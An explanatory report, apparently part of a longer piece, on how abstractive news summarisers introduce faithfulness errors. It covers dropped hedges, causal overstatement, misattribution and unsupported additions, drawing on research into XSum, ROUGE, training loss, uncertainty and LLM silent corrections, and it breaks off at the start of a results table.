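# Faithfulness errors in abstractive news summarisation: dropped hedges, invented causes and changed attributions

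## What abstractive news summarisers do and what counts as a faithfulness error

Automatic summarisation shortens a text while keeping its main information. An extractive summariser copies sentences or passages from the article. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, so it can compress, reword and combine material. These sentences can be fluent and on topic but wrong about the article. Some errors are crude, such as an invented name. Others are slight changes of wording that turn a tentative finding into a fact, turn a correlation into a cause, or attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

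A short news item, invented for illustration, has room for all of them:

> Adults who drank three or more cups of coffee a day were 12% less likely to develop gout, a study of 40,000 people suggests. "We found an association, and diet may explain it," said Dr Lee, who led the study. The National Coffee Board said coffee was protective.

An extractive summariser might output the first sentence unchanged. An abstractive one might produce "Coffee drinkers may be less prone to gout, according to a large study", which the item supports but does not contain. In practice the difference is one of degree. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) grades summary sentences by how much they copy: a whole sentence, an unbroken stretch of one, a sentence with some words deleted, or fragments of several sentences joined together. Sentences that copy less than this are mostly new wording.

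### How a model produces a summary

Most abstractive summarisers before large language models were sequence-to-sequence models, which consist of an encoder and a decoder. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes a procedure that later models kept in outline. The encoder reads the article as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token *i* into a list of numbers, *h*ᵢ, that represents the token in its context. The decoder then produces the summary from left to right. At each step it gives every article token a weight *a*ᵢ, where the weights add up to one, and computes the weighted sum Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. This sum, called the context vector, condenses the parts of the article that matter for the next word. The decoder uses the context vector and its record of the words so far to calculate a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It outputs one word, takes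 that word as input for the next step, and repeats the process until the summary ends. In the paper's example, heavy weights on "victorious" and "win" in a football report lead to the new word "beat".

To train such a model, researchers give it articles paired with reference summaries, which are summaries that people wrote. The training loss at each step is −log P(*w*\*), where *w*\* is the next word of the reference, so the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the human's choice. Neither this formula nor the word-by-word loop contains a check of the finished sentence against the article. Take the coffee item, and suppose the decoder has got as far as "a study". The words "suggests", "finds" and "shows" would all be fluent next, and whether the caution in the original survives depends on which of them wins. (Most systems soften this a little with beam search: they keep a handful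 of partial summaries alive at once and output the one with the highest overall probability. That still selects for probability.)

BART and PEGASUS, two models that recur throughout the research on faithfulness, follow this scheme but are first trained on a large amount of ordinary text. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) blanked out stretches of text and shuffled the sentences in documents, then trained the model to restore the originals. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a task closer to summarising, in which they removed the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of a document and trained the model to regenerate them from the remaining text. After this pre-training, the models go through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on pairs of articles and reference summaries.

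### The two news datasets and ROUGE

The pairs mostly come from two collections. CNN/DailyMail takes articles from the two outlets' websites and uses the bullet-point highlights beside them as reference summaries. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs, in which articles average 781 tokens and summaries 56. XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, holds 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Its reference summary is the article's opening sentence and its source is the rest of the article, so the summary often contains facts that the source lacks. XSum is also far more abstractive. About 83% of the two-word sequences in its reference summaries do not occur in the source, compared with about 54% for both CNN and the Daily Mail.

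Models learn how much to reword from the collection they are trained on. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) compared two models on 50 XSum articles and found that 97% of the summary's words overlapped with the source for a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 68% for a PEGASUS model fine-tuned on XSum. Summaries that reword more also tend to contain more errors. When Durmus and colleagues had people judge sentences from BERTSum, a 2019 model, the judges found them faithful to the article 95% of the time if the model had been trained on CNN/DailyMail and 61% of the time if it had been trained on XSum.

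The usual score for summaries is ROUGE (Lin, 2004), which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary. In its basic form, ROUGE-N is the number of N-word sequences that the two share, divided by the number in the reference. Summaries with different meanings can therefore get the same score. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one of the reference's three word pairs ("the gunman"). ROUGE-L, a variant that gives credit for words in the right order, scores the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

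ROUGE gives hedging words no extra weight either. Suppose the reference for the coffee item were "Adults who drank three or more cups of coffee a day were 12% less likely to develop gout, a study suggests". A summary that dropped only the last three words would match 18 of the 21 words and get a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86, the same as if it had dropped any other three words. ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the source, so a summary can score higher for repeating an unsupported detail in the reference.

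### From fine-tuning to prompts

From about 2022, researchers could type an instruction to a large language model instead of fine-tuning a summariser. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, used little more than "Summarize the above article in N sentences". A large language model still produces one token after another, but the article sits in the prompt and the model has not been trained on a particular newspaper's summaries. Goyal and colleagues showed readers summaries of recent CNN and BBC articles from GPT-3 and two fine-tuned models. A majority of readers picked GPT-3's summary as the best, or joint best, for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. On the standard test sets, however, GPT-3 scored about seven ROUGE-L points below the fine-tuned models.

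Size alone did not bring this about. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared ten models and found that what mattered was instruction tuning, meaning further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. A small instruction-tuned GPT-3 produced more coherent and relevant summaries than the plain version with 500 times as many parameters. Crowd workers also gave each summary a yes or no for faithfulness, on 100 articles from each dataset:

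| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest instruction-tuned GPT-3, prompted without examples | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| The datasets' own reference summaries | 0.84 | 0.37 |

In a 2024 talk, *Addressing Large Language Models that Lie*, McKeown, a co-author of the benchmark, later called the summarisation of single news articles "solved". That is a fair reading of the benchmark's scores, but the claim is broader than the scores, which cover only GPT-3-era models. The best of these models also copied much more from the articles than freelance writers did on the same task, which is an easy way to stay faithful. Each summary received one yes-or-no rating, so the scores don't show whether a lost "may" counted as an error. Later evaluations do not necessarily fill that gap. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025)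 scored prompted models on CNN/DailyMail with ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and both compare a summary with a reference summary.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source supports. Ideally the source entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. A summary is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. A summary can have either property without the other. If the newspaper misprinted the size of the coffee study and the real number was 4,000, a summary that repeats "40,000" is faithful but false. A summary that explains that gout is a form of arthritis is correct, but it is unfaithful because the item doesn't include that information.

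Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give a real case of the second kind. A BBC article described Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London without naming the election year. One model's summary added "2016", which was right. (It also renamed him "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination.)

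Maynez and colleagues report no consensus among researchers on whether a true addition counts as an error. They think it does not if it makes the summary better, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that such additions could improve a summary. But at least in the models of that time, most additions were not true. On 500 XSum articles, 73.1% of the summaries from the best model in Maynez and colleagues' human evaluation contained unsupported material, and annotators unanimously judged only 7.8% of all its summaries to be unsupported but true. A reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether an addition is true. So it makes sense to judge faithfulness separately from truth and count "2016" as unfaithful, even though it is correct.

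Unfaithful statements can be intrinsic or extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts or distorts something in the source, while an extrinsic error adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. McKeown illustrates both with a boxing story in which the former champion Lennox Lewis says that Wladimir Klitschko has a "chink in his armour". BART's summary attributed the weakness to Klitschko's opponent, Anthony Joshua, which is an intrinsic error. The error would have been extrinsic if the summary had named Joe Biden instead.

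Some authors define intrinsic errors more narrowly. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) counts only contradictions, such as moving an earthquake from 2020 to 2015. That works for dates and names but not for changes of emphasis. A summary that turns "may" into "does" seldom contradicts the source outright and introduces no new topic, so it would fit neither category, which is why the wider definition includes distortion.

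### Four ways to get the coffee item wrong

Three more terms are needed to describe the subtler errors. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "appears to". Attribution is the part of a sentence that tells the reader who made a claim or where it comes from. Claim strength is a four-step scale for statements about two things:

- no relationship stated ("researchers studied coffee and gout")
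- correlational ("coffee drinkers were less likely to develop gout")
- conditionally causal ("coffee may prevent gout")
- causal ("coffee prevents gout")

Here are four faulty summaries of the coffee item, also invented:

- (a) "Adults who drank three or more cups of coffee a day were 12% less likely to develop gout."
- (b) "Drinking coffee cuts the risk of gout by 12%, a study suggests."
- (c) "Coffee is protective, said Dr Lee."
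- (d) "Adults in Denmark who drank three or more cups of coffee a day were 12% less likely to develop gout, a study suggests."

Summary (a) consists entirely of words from the source, in their original order. It drops "a study of 40,000 people suggests", which contained both the hedge and the attribution. The claim is still correlational, but a provisional result from one study now reads as an established fact about adults in general. An evaluation's design can make such errors easy to miss. Durmus and colleagues would have excluded summary (a) from their human evaluation, because they left out every sentence that was an exact copy or an unbroken piece of a source sentence, on the reasonable assumption that such sentences are nearly always faithful.

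In (b) the hedge and the attribution survive and the claim strength changes. The source reports that coffee drinkers developed gout less often, and Dr Lee warns that their diet may be the reason. "Cuts the risk" makes coffee the cause. One could argue that "suggests" pulls the sentence back down to conditionally causal, but that is still a step above anything the study found. The attribution arguably makes matters worse, since it credits the study with a conclusion that its leader declined to draw. (The summary also drops the "three or more cups", so the 12% now seems to apply to any amount of coffee.)

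The claim in (c) appears almost word for word in the source, but there it is attributed to the National Coffee Board. The summary attributes it to the scientist who had just offered another explanation. Checking whether the source contains the words "coffee", "protective" and "Dr Lee" would not reveal the error. All three errors are intrinsic, because each distorts material in the source.

Summary (d) keeps the hedge, the attribution and the strength of the claim, but adds a country, Denmark. The source does not give a location, so the error is extrinsic. The study may well have taken place in Denmark, in which case (d) is factual but still unfaithful.

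Real summaries can combine several of these faults in one sentence. Lewis and colleagues print a BART summary of a news article about coral reefs off Fiji. The article reported that fish ate algae off the corals, that this "appeared" to make the corals more resistant to a bacterium, and that the researchers "suggested" algae, like warming water, "might" weaken the corals' defences. In BART's summary, fisheries "are protecting coral reefs" from global warming, and the work was published in Science. The summary drops all three hedges, changes the fish to fisheries, and turns a comparison between algae and warming into protection against warming. Lewis and colleagues noticed that the source did not mention Science. They did not remark on the missing hedges, and they cited the link to global warming as an example of the model's ability to make inferences.

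## Why summarisers write what the source does not support

Errors like those in the coral reef summary have several causes, including how a model generates text and what it learned from. In XSum, most of the reference summaries that models learn from are also unfaithful to their source articles.

### Reference summaries that add facts

Many reference summaries in XSum contain details that the rest of the article lacks, because XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference. Training rewards a model for predicting those details even though they are missing from its input, so it learns to write details that the source does not support.

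Maynez and colleagues measured the result. They picked 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and gathered five one-sentence summaries of each: the BBC's own sentence and the outputs of four models. Three trained annotators went through every pair of article and summary, marked the words that the article did not support, and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. An error counted only if all three annotators had marked the same word, so these shares are more likely too low than too high:

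| Summaries | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Either | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 30.0 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 30.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 32.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 38.4 |
| BBC reference summaries | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

PTGen, from See and colleagues, can copy words directly from the source. Narayan and colleagues published TConvS2S with XSum. TranS2S and BertS2S share a design, but BertS2S starts from the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model.

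The models seem to have learned extrinsic errors from the BBC's summary sentences, which contain more of them than any model's output, though the models come close to that rate. The journalists knew the facts they were adding, but more than 90% of BertS2S's unsupported additions were wrong.

Intrinsic errors need another explanation, since the models made them more than twice as often as the journalists. The journalists' intrinsic errors could also be harmless. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, "President Obama" in the summary counts as an intrinsic error. PTGen had the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones. It copied words from the article but still combined them wrongly, much as summary (c) of the coffee item wrongly joins a real speaker to a real claim.

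ROUGE detected little of this. For individual summaries, its rank correlation with the faithfulness judgements was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For the article about Zac Goldsmith, PTGen invented a UKIP leader called "Nigel Goldsmith" and made him mayor of London. That summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, not far below the 50.0 of a TConvS2S summary that got the candidate and the election right. ROUGE did give its highest score to the most faithful of the four systems, so it was more useful for ranking systems than for judging individual summaries. A classifier trained to recognise entailment did better on individual summaries, with a correlation of 0.43.

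Cutting off the end of a source can create mismatched training pairs, as the BBC's practice of opening with fresh details does. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, using Multi-News, a collection of news article clusters with summaries by professional editors. They gave one BART model up to 800 words of each cluster and another up to 500, but kept the reference summaries the same, so the second model trained on more statements that its input did not support. People judged 73.5% of the first model's summaries faithful and 66.5% of the second's. The 500-word model also reworded more, but when Dreyer and colleagues compared the two at the same level of rewording, it still scored lower, at 64.4% against 68.9%.

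Goyal and colleagues gave complete BBC articles from 2022, including the opening sentence, to BRIO, a fine-tuned model with the best scores of its day. For about 30% of the articles, the XSum-trained version produced very poor output, such as what looks like a photo credit. They then searched the beam for a better candidate. If there was none, they removed the opening sentence to match the training articles, which lacked theirs. Removing it often introduced factual errors.

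### What the training loss leaves out

Mismatched references would do less harm if training punished unsupported words more than other mistakes. It doesn't. For a source *x* and a reference summary with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the losses at the single steps add up to

L = −Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Each term in the training loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the reference's next token. It does not change with how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong words, or with how much the token matters to the meaning.

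The loss can rise by the same amount whether the word a model prefers changes a summary's meaning or barely affects it. The 21-word reference for the coffee item ends in "a study suggests". If each word is one token and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, each word adds 0.69 to the loss, using natural logarithms, for a total of 14.6. If the model instead gives 0.2 to "suggests" and 0.8 to "shows", the total rises by 0.92, or about 6%. It would rise by the same amount if the model gave 0.2 to "adults" and 0.8 to "people" instead, even though "shows" makes a tentative result sound established and "people" changes almost nothing. A dropped "may" is likewise one token among many.

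A small increase in training loss can also lead to a constant error. Suppose the correct word is "suggests", and a model gives it a probability of 0.4 and "shows" 0.6. Its loss on that word is only 0.22 nats higher than if it gave each word 0.5, but a decoder that always picks the more probable word will write "shows" every time.

Maynez and colleagues point out that a text inconsistent with the source can have a reasonable likelihood under the model. The training loss can even reward guessing. If a reference summary contains "2016" and its source doesn't, the model gets a lower loss by putting some probability on a plausible year than by spreading it over words that the source supports.

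This does not mean that the loss alone produces unfaithful summaries. PEGASUS was trained in the same way on CNN/DailyMail, and Zhang and colleagues' crowd workers rated 97% of those summaries faithful. Pretraining also matters. BertS2S, which was pretrained, and TranS2S, which was not, had the same design and the same XSum training pairs, yet 26.9% of BertS2S's summaries were free of errors, compared with 20.7% of TranS2S's. It is fairer to say that the loss trains a model to imitate the reference summaries and adds no incentive to stay faithful to the source.

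### Copying and rewording

Models trained on CNN/DailyMail are faithful partly because they copy from the source. Durmus and colleagues had people judge 200 sentences for each pairing of model and dataset. When See and colleagues' model was trained on CNN/DailyMail, 70% of its sentences were judged faithful, and 13% of the three-word sequences in its sentences were new. When it was trained on XSum, 40% of its sentences were judged faithful, and 97% of the sequences were new. Contradictions were more common in the CNN/DailyMail models, and additions were more common in the XSum models.

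However, a better model can evidently reword more than a weaker one and still make fewer mistakes. On CNN/DailyMail, BERTSum used three times as many new three-word sequences as See and colleagues' model (39%), and judges found it faithful 95% of the time.

Comparing datasets also mixes up two causes, because the references change along with the amount of copying. Dreyer and colleagues separated them by making a trained model copy more or less without retraining it. As the model writes, their method looks for stretches of text that the summary shares with the source. It multiplies the summary's probability by a penalty for each shared stretch *f*:

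λ(*f*) = 2^(−|*f*|²/*h*²)

|*f*| is the length of the stretch and *h* is a setting. With *h* = 2, a two-word stretch halves the probability, a four-word stretch divides it by 16, and a ten-word stretch divides it by about 33 million. Ten separate words from the article divide it by less than six. The model can therefore keep using the article's vocabulary but has to give up its phrases. Dividing by λ instead of multiplying turns the penalty into a reward for copying.

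Dreyer and colleagues applied this to BART models and measured new wording on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is one minus the harmonic mean of several measures of overlap with the source, covering sequences of one to four words and longer runs with gaps. For each setting, crowd workers judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries. Dreyer and colleagues call the result factuality but define it as consistency with the source, which this report calls faithfulness.

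| Setting | CNN/DailyMail: new wording | Faithful | XSum: new wording | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded (*h* = 2) | 9.7 | 94.8% | 74.5 | 51.7% |
| No constraint | 17.6 | 91.2% | 80.8 | 45.3% |
| Copying penalised (*h* = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0% | 84.0 | 43.7% |
| Copying penalised more (*h* = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7% | 88.3 | 40.7% |

Faithfulness falls in both models as new wording increases. Some of the fall may come from the penalty rather than from rewording itself, because the penalty pushes a model towards sentences to which it assigns a lower probability. But the XSum model, when rewarded for copying, is 25 points less faithful than the CNN/DailyMail model when it rewords most, even though the two reword about equally (74.5 and 70.8). Training on XSum must therefore reduce faithfulness in some way that rewording doesn't account for.

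(The paper's own headline comparison is 84.4% against 56.7% at a new-wording score of 50. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, since even a stronger reward for copying got that model down only to 55.8.)

The XSum scoring was also lenient. Dreyer and colleagues put the opening sentences back into the articles before people judged the summaries, so a model got credit for correctly guessing a missing detail, yet more than half of its summaries still failed.

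One of their examples shows how a model can introduce errors when it has to find new words. An article reported that the National Zoo's panda cub "made his debut Wednesday" in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries that kept more of the article's phrasing got this right. The most heavily reworded summary turned the debut into a five-minute, live-streamed birth on Wednesday.

### Uncertainty about the next word

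New wording is riskier partly because the model has more options when it isn't copying. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured this with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two are equally likely and 2.3 when ten are. They counted only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so that thousands of very unlikely ones would not affect the result.

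"Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty" examined PEGASUS and BART, each fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, and compared word pairs in the summaries that also occurred in the source with pairs that did not. On CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy of the models' predictions was 0.95 for pairs found in the source and 2.27 for new pairs, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among two or three words and among nearly ten. On XSum the gap was smaller, at 1.20 and 1.75.

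Uncertainty also varies with position in the sentence. The CNN/DailyMail models are very uncertain at the beginning, but the entropy drops below 2 after the first fifth of the sentence. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model making a few hard choices to select a source sentence and then copying it. On XSum, the entropy starts to drop considerably only in the last fifth, so the model is still choosing among many possible words for most of the sentence. Entropy is lowest in short factual units. No word in "16 felony counts" has an entropy above 0.07, whereas the clause "who has not been identified" averages 2.2.

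When entropy is low, much of the models' attention goes to places in the article that contain both the word just written and the word about to follow. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model finds the last word it wrote in the article and then copies the word after it. After "National Coffee", for instance, it would copy "Board".

They did not measure faithfulness, and high entropy is not an error in itself. If a model gives similar probabilities to "adults" and "people", neither word is likely to be a serious error. But it may also give similar probabilities to "suggests", "finds" and "shows", which differ in how strongly they state a claim. Entropy alone doesn't show whether the choice of word affects the meaning, but some decoding methods still use uncertainty as a warning sign.

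### Knowledge that overrides the article

A model can also be unfaithful with high confidence when the article contradicts what it learned in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, use the term "harmful factuality hallucination" for cases where the source contains a false statement and the model replaces it with the true one without flagging the change. The result is factual but still an intrinsic error.

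To provoke silent corrections, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with wrong ones. In the soft version, they added random noise to a name's numerical representation and took the nearest word in BERT's vocabulary, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. In the hard version, GPT-4o chose a plausible substitute of the same type. The researchers then gave the models the altered text with the instruction "Summarize the given text." A program counted a silent correction whenever the summary contained the original name and not the false one.

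As a share of all altered names, such corrections are rare, but mainly because summaries leave most names out. GPT-4o omitted 83% of the altered names in the soft version and 78% in the hard one. The right-hand column below uses the same results but counts only names that the summary mentioned in either form:

| Model | Silently corrected, of all altered names (soft / hard) | Of those mentioned (soft / hard) |
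|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% / 3.5% | 41% / 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% / 2.5% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% / 2.1% | 32% / 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% / 1.5% | 19% / 8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.8% / 1.9% | 20% / 6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.9% / 1.5% | 6% / 5% |

When GPT-4o had to name the person or place, it went back to the true name about a third of the time in the soft version and a tenth of the time in the hard one. The soft version replaces even multi-word names with a single word, which may look more like a mistake.

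Li and colleagues conclude that larger models do this more, because they know more. That fits the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and, at least in the soft version, the Llama models. They also describe models trained to reason as more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the results for o4-mini, a reasoning model that had the highest rates of all.

A name's position in the text seemed to matter a great deal. In the soft version, GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of altered names in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that the model pays more attention to the beginning, or that Wikipedia puts the important facts there. Much of the gap arises because the summaries seldom mention names from the end of a text. Among the names they did mention, the rates were about 41% in the first quarter and 21% in the last.

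For a closer look at what the models were doing, Li and colleagues turned to summaries in which both the true and the false name appeared. They found three mechanisms:

- **Error correction.** The model contrasts the two names. A text that makes Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain leads to a summary in which it is "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro".
- **Mixed-up references.** The model treats two names for one thing as two things, such as IBM and International Business Machines, or confuses two things that share a name, such as George Washington and the city.
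- **Conflation.** The model merges separate facts into an event that never happened. One sentence about a film with Leonardo DiCaprio and another about Brad Pitt's award become an award-winning film with both actors.

GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each mechanism appeared in a sample of these outputs. In the soft version, error correction was clearly the strongest mechanism in GPT-4.1's own summaries, but about level with conflation in GPT-4o's. These ratings are weak evidence about silent corrections, because silent corrections leave no trace of the false name.

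Telling the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge cut silent corrections by about half. In the soft version, the share of altered names that GPT-4.1 silently corrected fell from over 5% to under 2.5%.

The texts came from Wikipedia and the errors were artificial, so the rates don't carry over to journalism, though the mechanism could. News can also conflict with a model's training data when the article is correct. If an article names a minister who took office last week, the name will conflict with what an older model learned in training, and "correcting" it would make the summary false as well as unfaithful. In the coffee item, a model whose training data mentions a National Coffee Association might attribute the Board's statement to that association.

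### From fine-tuned to prompted models

Prompting removed one of these causes, the pressure to imitate a particular newspaper's reference summaries. Goyal and colleagues' 2022 figures show the effect on rewording. BRIO followed its training data, and 61% of the two-word sequences in its summaries of BBC articles were new, compared with 36% for CNN. For prompted GPT-3, the shares were nearly equal, at 42% and 41%. A majority of readers picked BRIO's summary as the worst for 56% of the BBC articles and GPT-3's for 15%, and those who rejected BRIO's often mentioned misleading or incorrect information. However, the test measured preference, and Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave the readers no definition of quality. All three readers of an article agreed on GPT-3 in fewer than 30% of cases.

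Zhang and colleagues ran what amounts to the reverse experiment, by putting the references back. When they added five XSum articles with their reference summaries to the prompt, the faithfulness of the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Nothing in the model's weights had changed, so five examples were enough for it to pick up the habit. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references are better, it only slipped from 0.99 to 0.98. (The example articles were very short, at 50 to 150 tokens. An article of that length has little left to support a summary once its opening sentence is gone, which may have made the effect larger.)

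The other causes still apply to prompted models, which choose one token at a time and have far more stored knowledge than BART did. Telling a model to stick to the text does not solve the problem. In 2025 Vectara, a company that sells a program for detecting unfaithful statements, had models summarise more than 7,700 passages and told them not to make inferences or use outside knowledge. Its program flagged 3.3% of the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best performer, but more than 10% of those from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, and 13.6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro.

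Vectara did not test why strong reasoning models did worse. The models may infer more than the passage supports, or the detection program may mistake sound inferences for errors. The passages ranged from news to technical manuals and were up to 32,000 tokens long, so the error rates are not specific to news. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, warns that automatic detectors of this kind are still not very accurate at identifying such errors.

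*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) is the newest comparison of models with human writers. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, which include very long documents, science news, groups of documents and texts in 24 languages, but neither CNN/DailyMail nor XSum. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing who or what had written it. The human reference summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of every model on faithfulness and informativeness. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans.

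This looks like a reversal of 2023, when workers in a study by Zhang and colleagues rated only 37% of XSum's references faithful. The references may explain much of the difference, since XSum's were not written to summarise the text they came with. Liu and colleagues also had people write new summaries that no model could have seen in training, and the humans' lead over the models grew.

The automatic checks by Liu and colleagues are harder to interpret. Four programs measured factuality by splitting the summaries into single claims and looking for evidence in outside sources. The human summaries scored higher than the models' on average, by 0.04 to 0.13. When Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness by checking claims against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average only on the science news dataset, where they were still ahead in factuality. The instructions for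 that dataset invited writers to explain technical terms, and such explanations, like the statement that gout is a form of arthritis, are often true but missing from the source.

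## How summaries drop hedges

Summary (a) of the coffee item drops the words "a study of 40,000 people suggests", which makes the finding sound more certain than in the source. Belem, Wu and colleagues call such a change certainty distortion in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). Their experiments are the most direct evidence of how often language models cause it, although they used scientific findings and radiology reports instead of news articles.

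### Words that carry uncertainty

Writers can weaken a claim in many ways. The table shows five of them in invented sentences about coffee, with the result of deleting each one:

| Device | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | Coffee may lower the risk of gout | Coffee lowers the risk of gout |
| Verb such as "suggest" | The data suggest that coffee drinkers get less gout | Coffee drinkers get less gout |
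| Adverb | Diet probably explains the difference | Diet explains the difference |
| Condition | The advice will change if a trial confirms the result | The advice will change |
| Limit of scope | Adults over 50 who drank coffee had less gout | People who drank coffee had less gout |

In every row the shorter sentence is fluent and on topic, and it claims more.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, sorted hedges by what they cast doubt on. A writer can be unsure of a number ("approximately 250"), an extent ("mainly"), a probability ("possibly") or a condition ("if"). Writers can also hedge how they frame a finding ("we suspect" instead of "we conclude") or what they suggest people do about it. Pei and Jurgens asked trained annotators to rate the certainty of findings from research abstracts and American news. Findings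 with doubt about a probability or a recommendation were rated much less certain, and those with doubt about a number or an extent only slightly less. Dropping "about" from "about 12%" should therefore matter less than dropping "may" from "may lower".

Counting hedges is a poor way to measure certainty. In the same data, the number of hedges correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.55, where 1 is a perfect match). For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt but contains no word from the standard list of hedges.

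Some evaluation guidelines now include this error. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark for summaries of dialogue, has a category for opinions stated as fact, without a "might" or a "probably". *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist with six questions on certainty, including whether the summary turns a preliminary finding into an established fact, as summary (a) does.

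### How Belem and colleagues measured certainty

Let *c*(*x*) be the certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. If a model turns the source *x* into *y*, the difference in certainty is

δ = *c*(*y*) − *c*(*x*)

The certainty distortion rate is the share of texts for which δ is not zero, so a small shift counts as much as a large one. If a model rewrites 100 findings, making 30 sound more certain and 20 less certain, its rate is 50%, and it raises certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowers it.

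*c* is difficult to estimate. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to rate one text at a time, and Belem and colleagues found that these classifiers could detect a drop in certainty but could barely detect a rise. One classifier gave a sentence with "suggested" a 0.997 probability of being certain, and changing the verb to "strongly support" raised the probability only to 0.999.

They therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. They did not tell it which text was the original. The model reasoned about the signs of certainty in each text, then chose from five options, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts. If both answers favoured the same text but differed in strength, they kept the weaker answer. If the answers favoured different texts, the researchers counted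 the pair as a tie.

The researchers tested an early version of this judge, with three options instead of five, on pairs that they had constructed. It recognised 99 of 100 weakened findings and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. If the final version is similar, a distortion rate of about 13% could appear where nobody intended any distortion. (Some of those 13 shifts may be real, since the researchers themselves often disagreed about which of these pairs were equal.)

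The researchers tested the final version against human readers. After quality checks, 129 annotators remained, and each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers compared each annotator with the average of the others, the mean rank correlation was 0.34, while GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.47. So the judge matches the average reader better than a typical individual does, but that average comes from people who often disagreed. The judge's rates over hundreds of texts are therefore more trustworthy than its verdict on any one of them.

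### Rates for findings and radiology reports

The scientific material was 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, a collection that pairs findings in research papers with reports of them in news and tweets. Five models paraphrased each finding in one sentence and, separately, rewrote it in one sentence as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical material was 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased these and also put them into simpler language. The last two columns show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it:

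| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Raised per lowered, science | Raised per lowered, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
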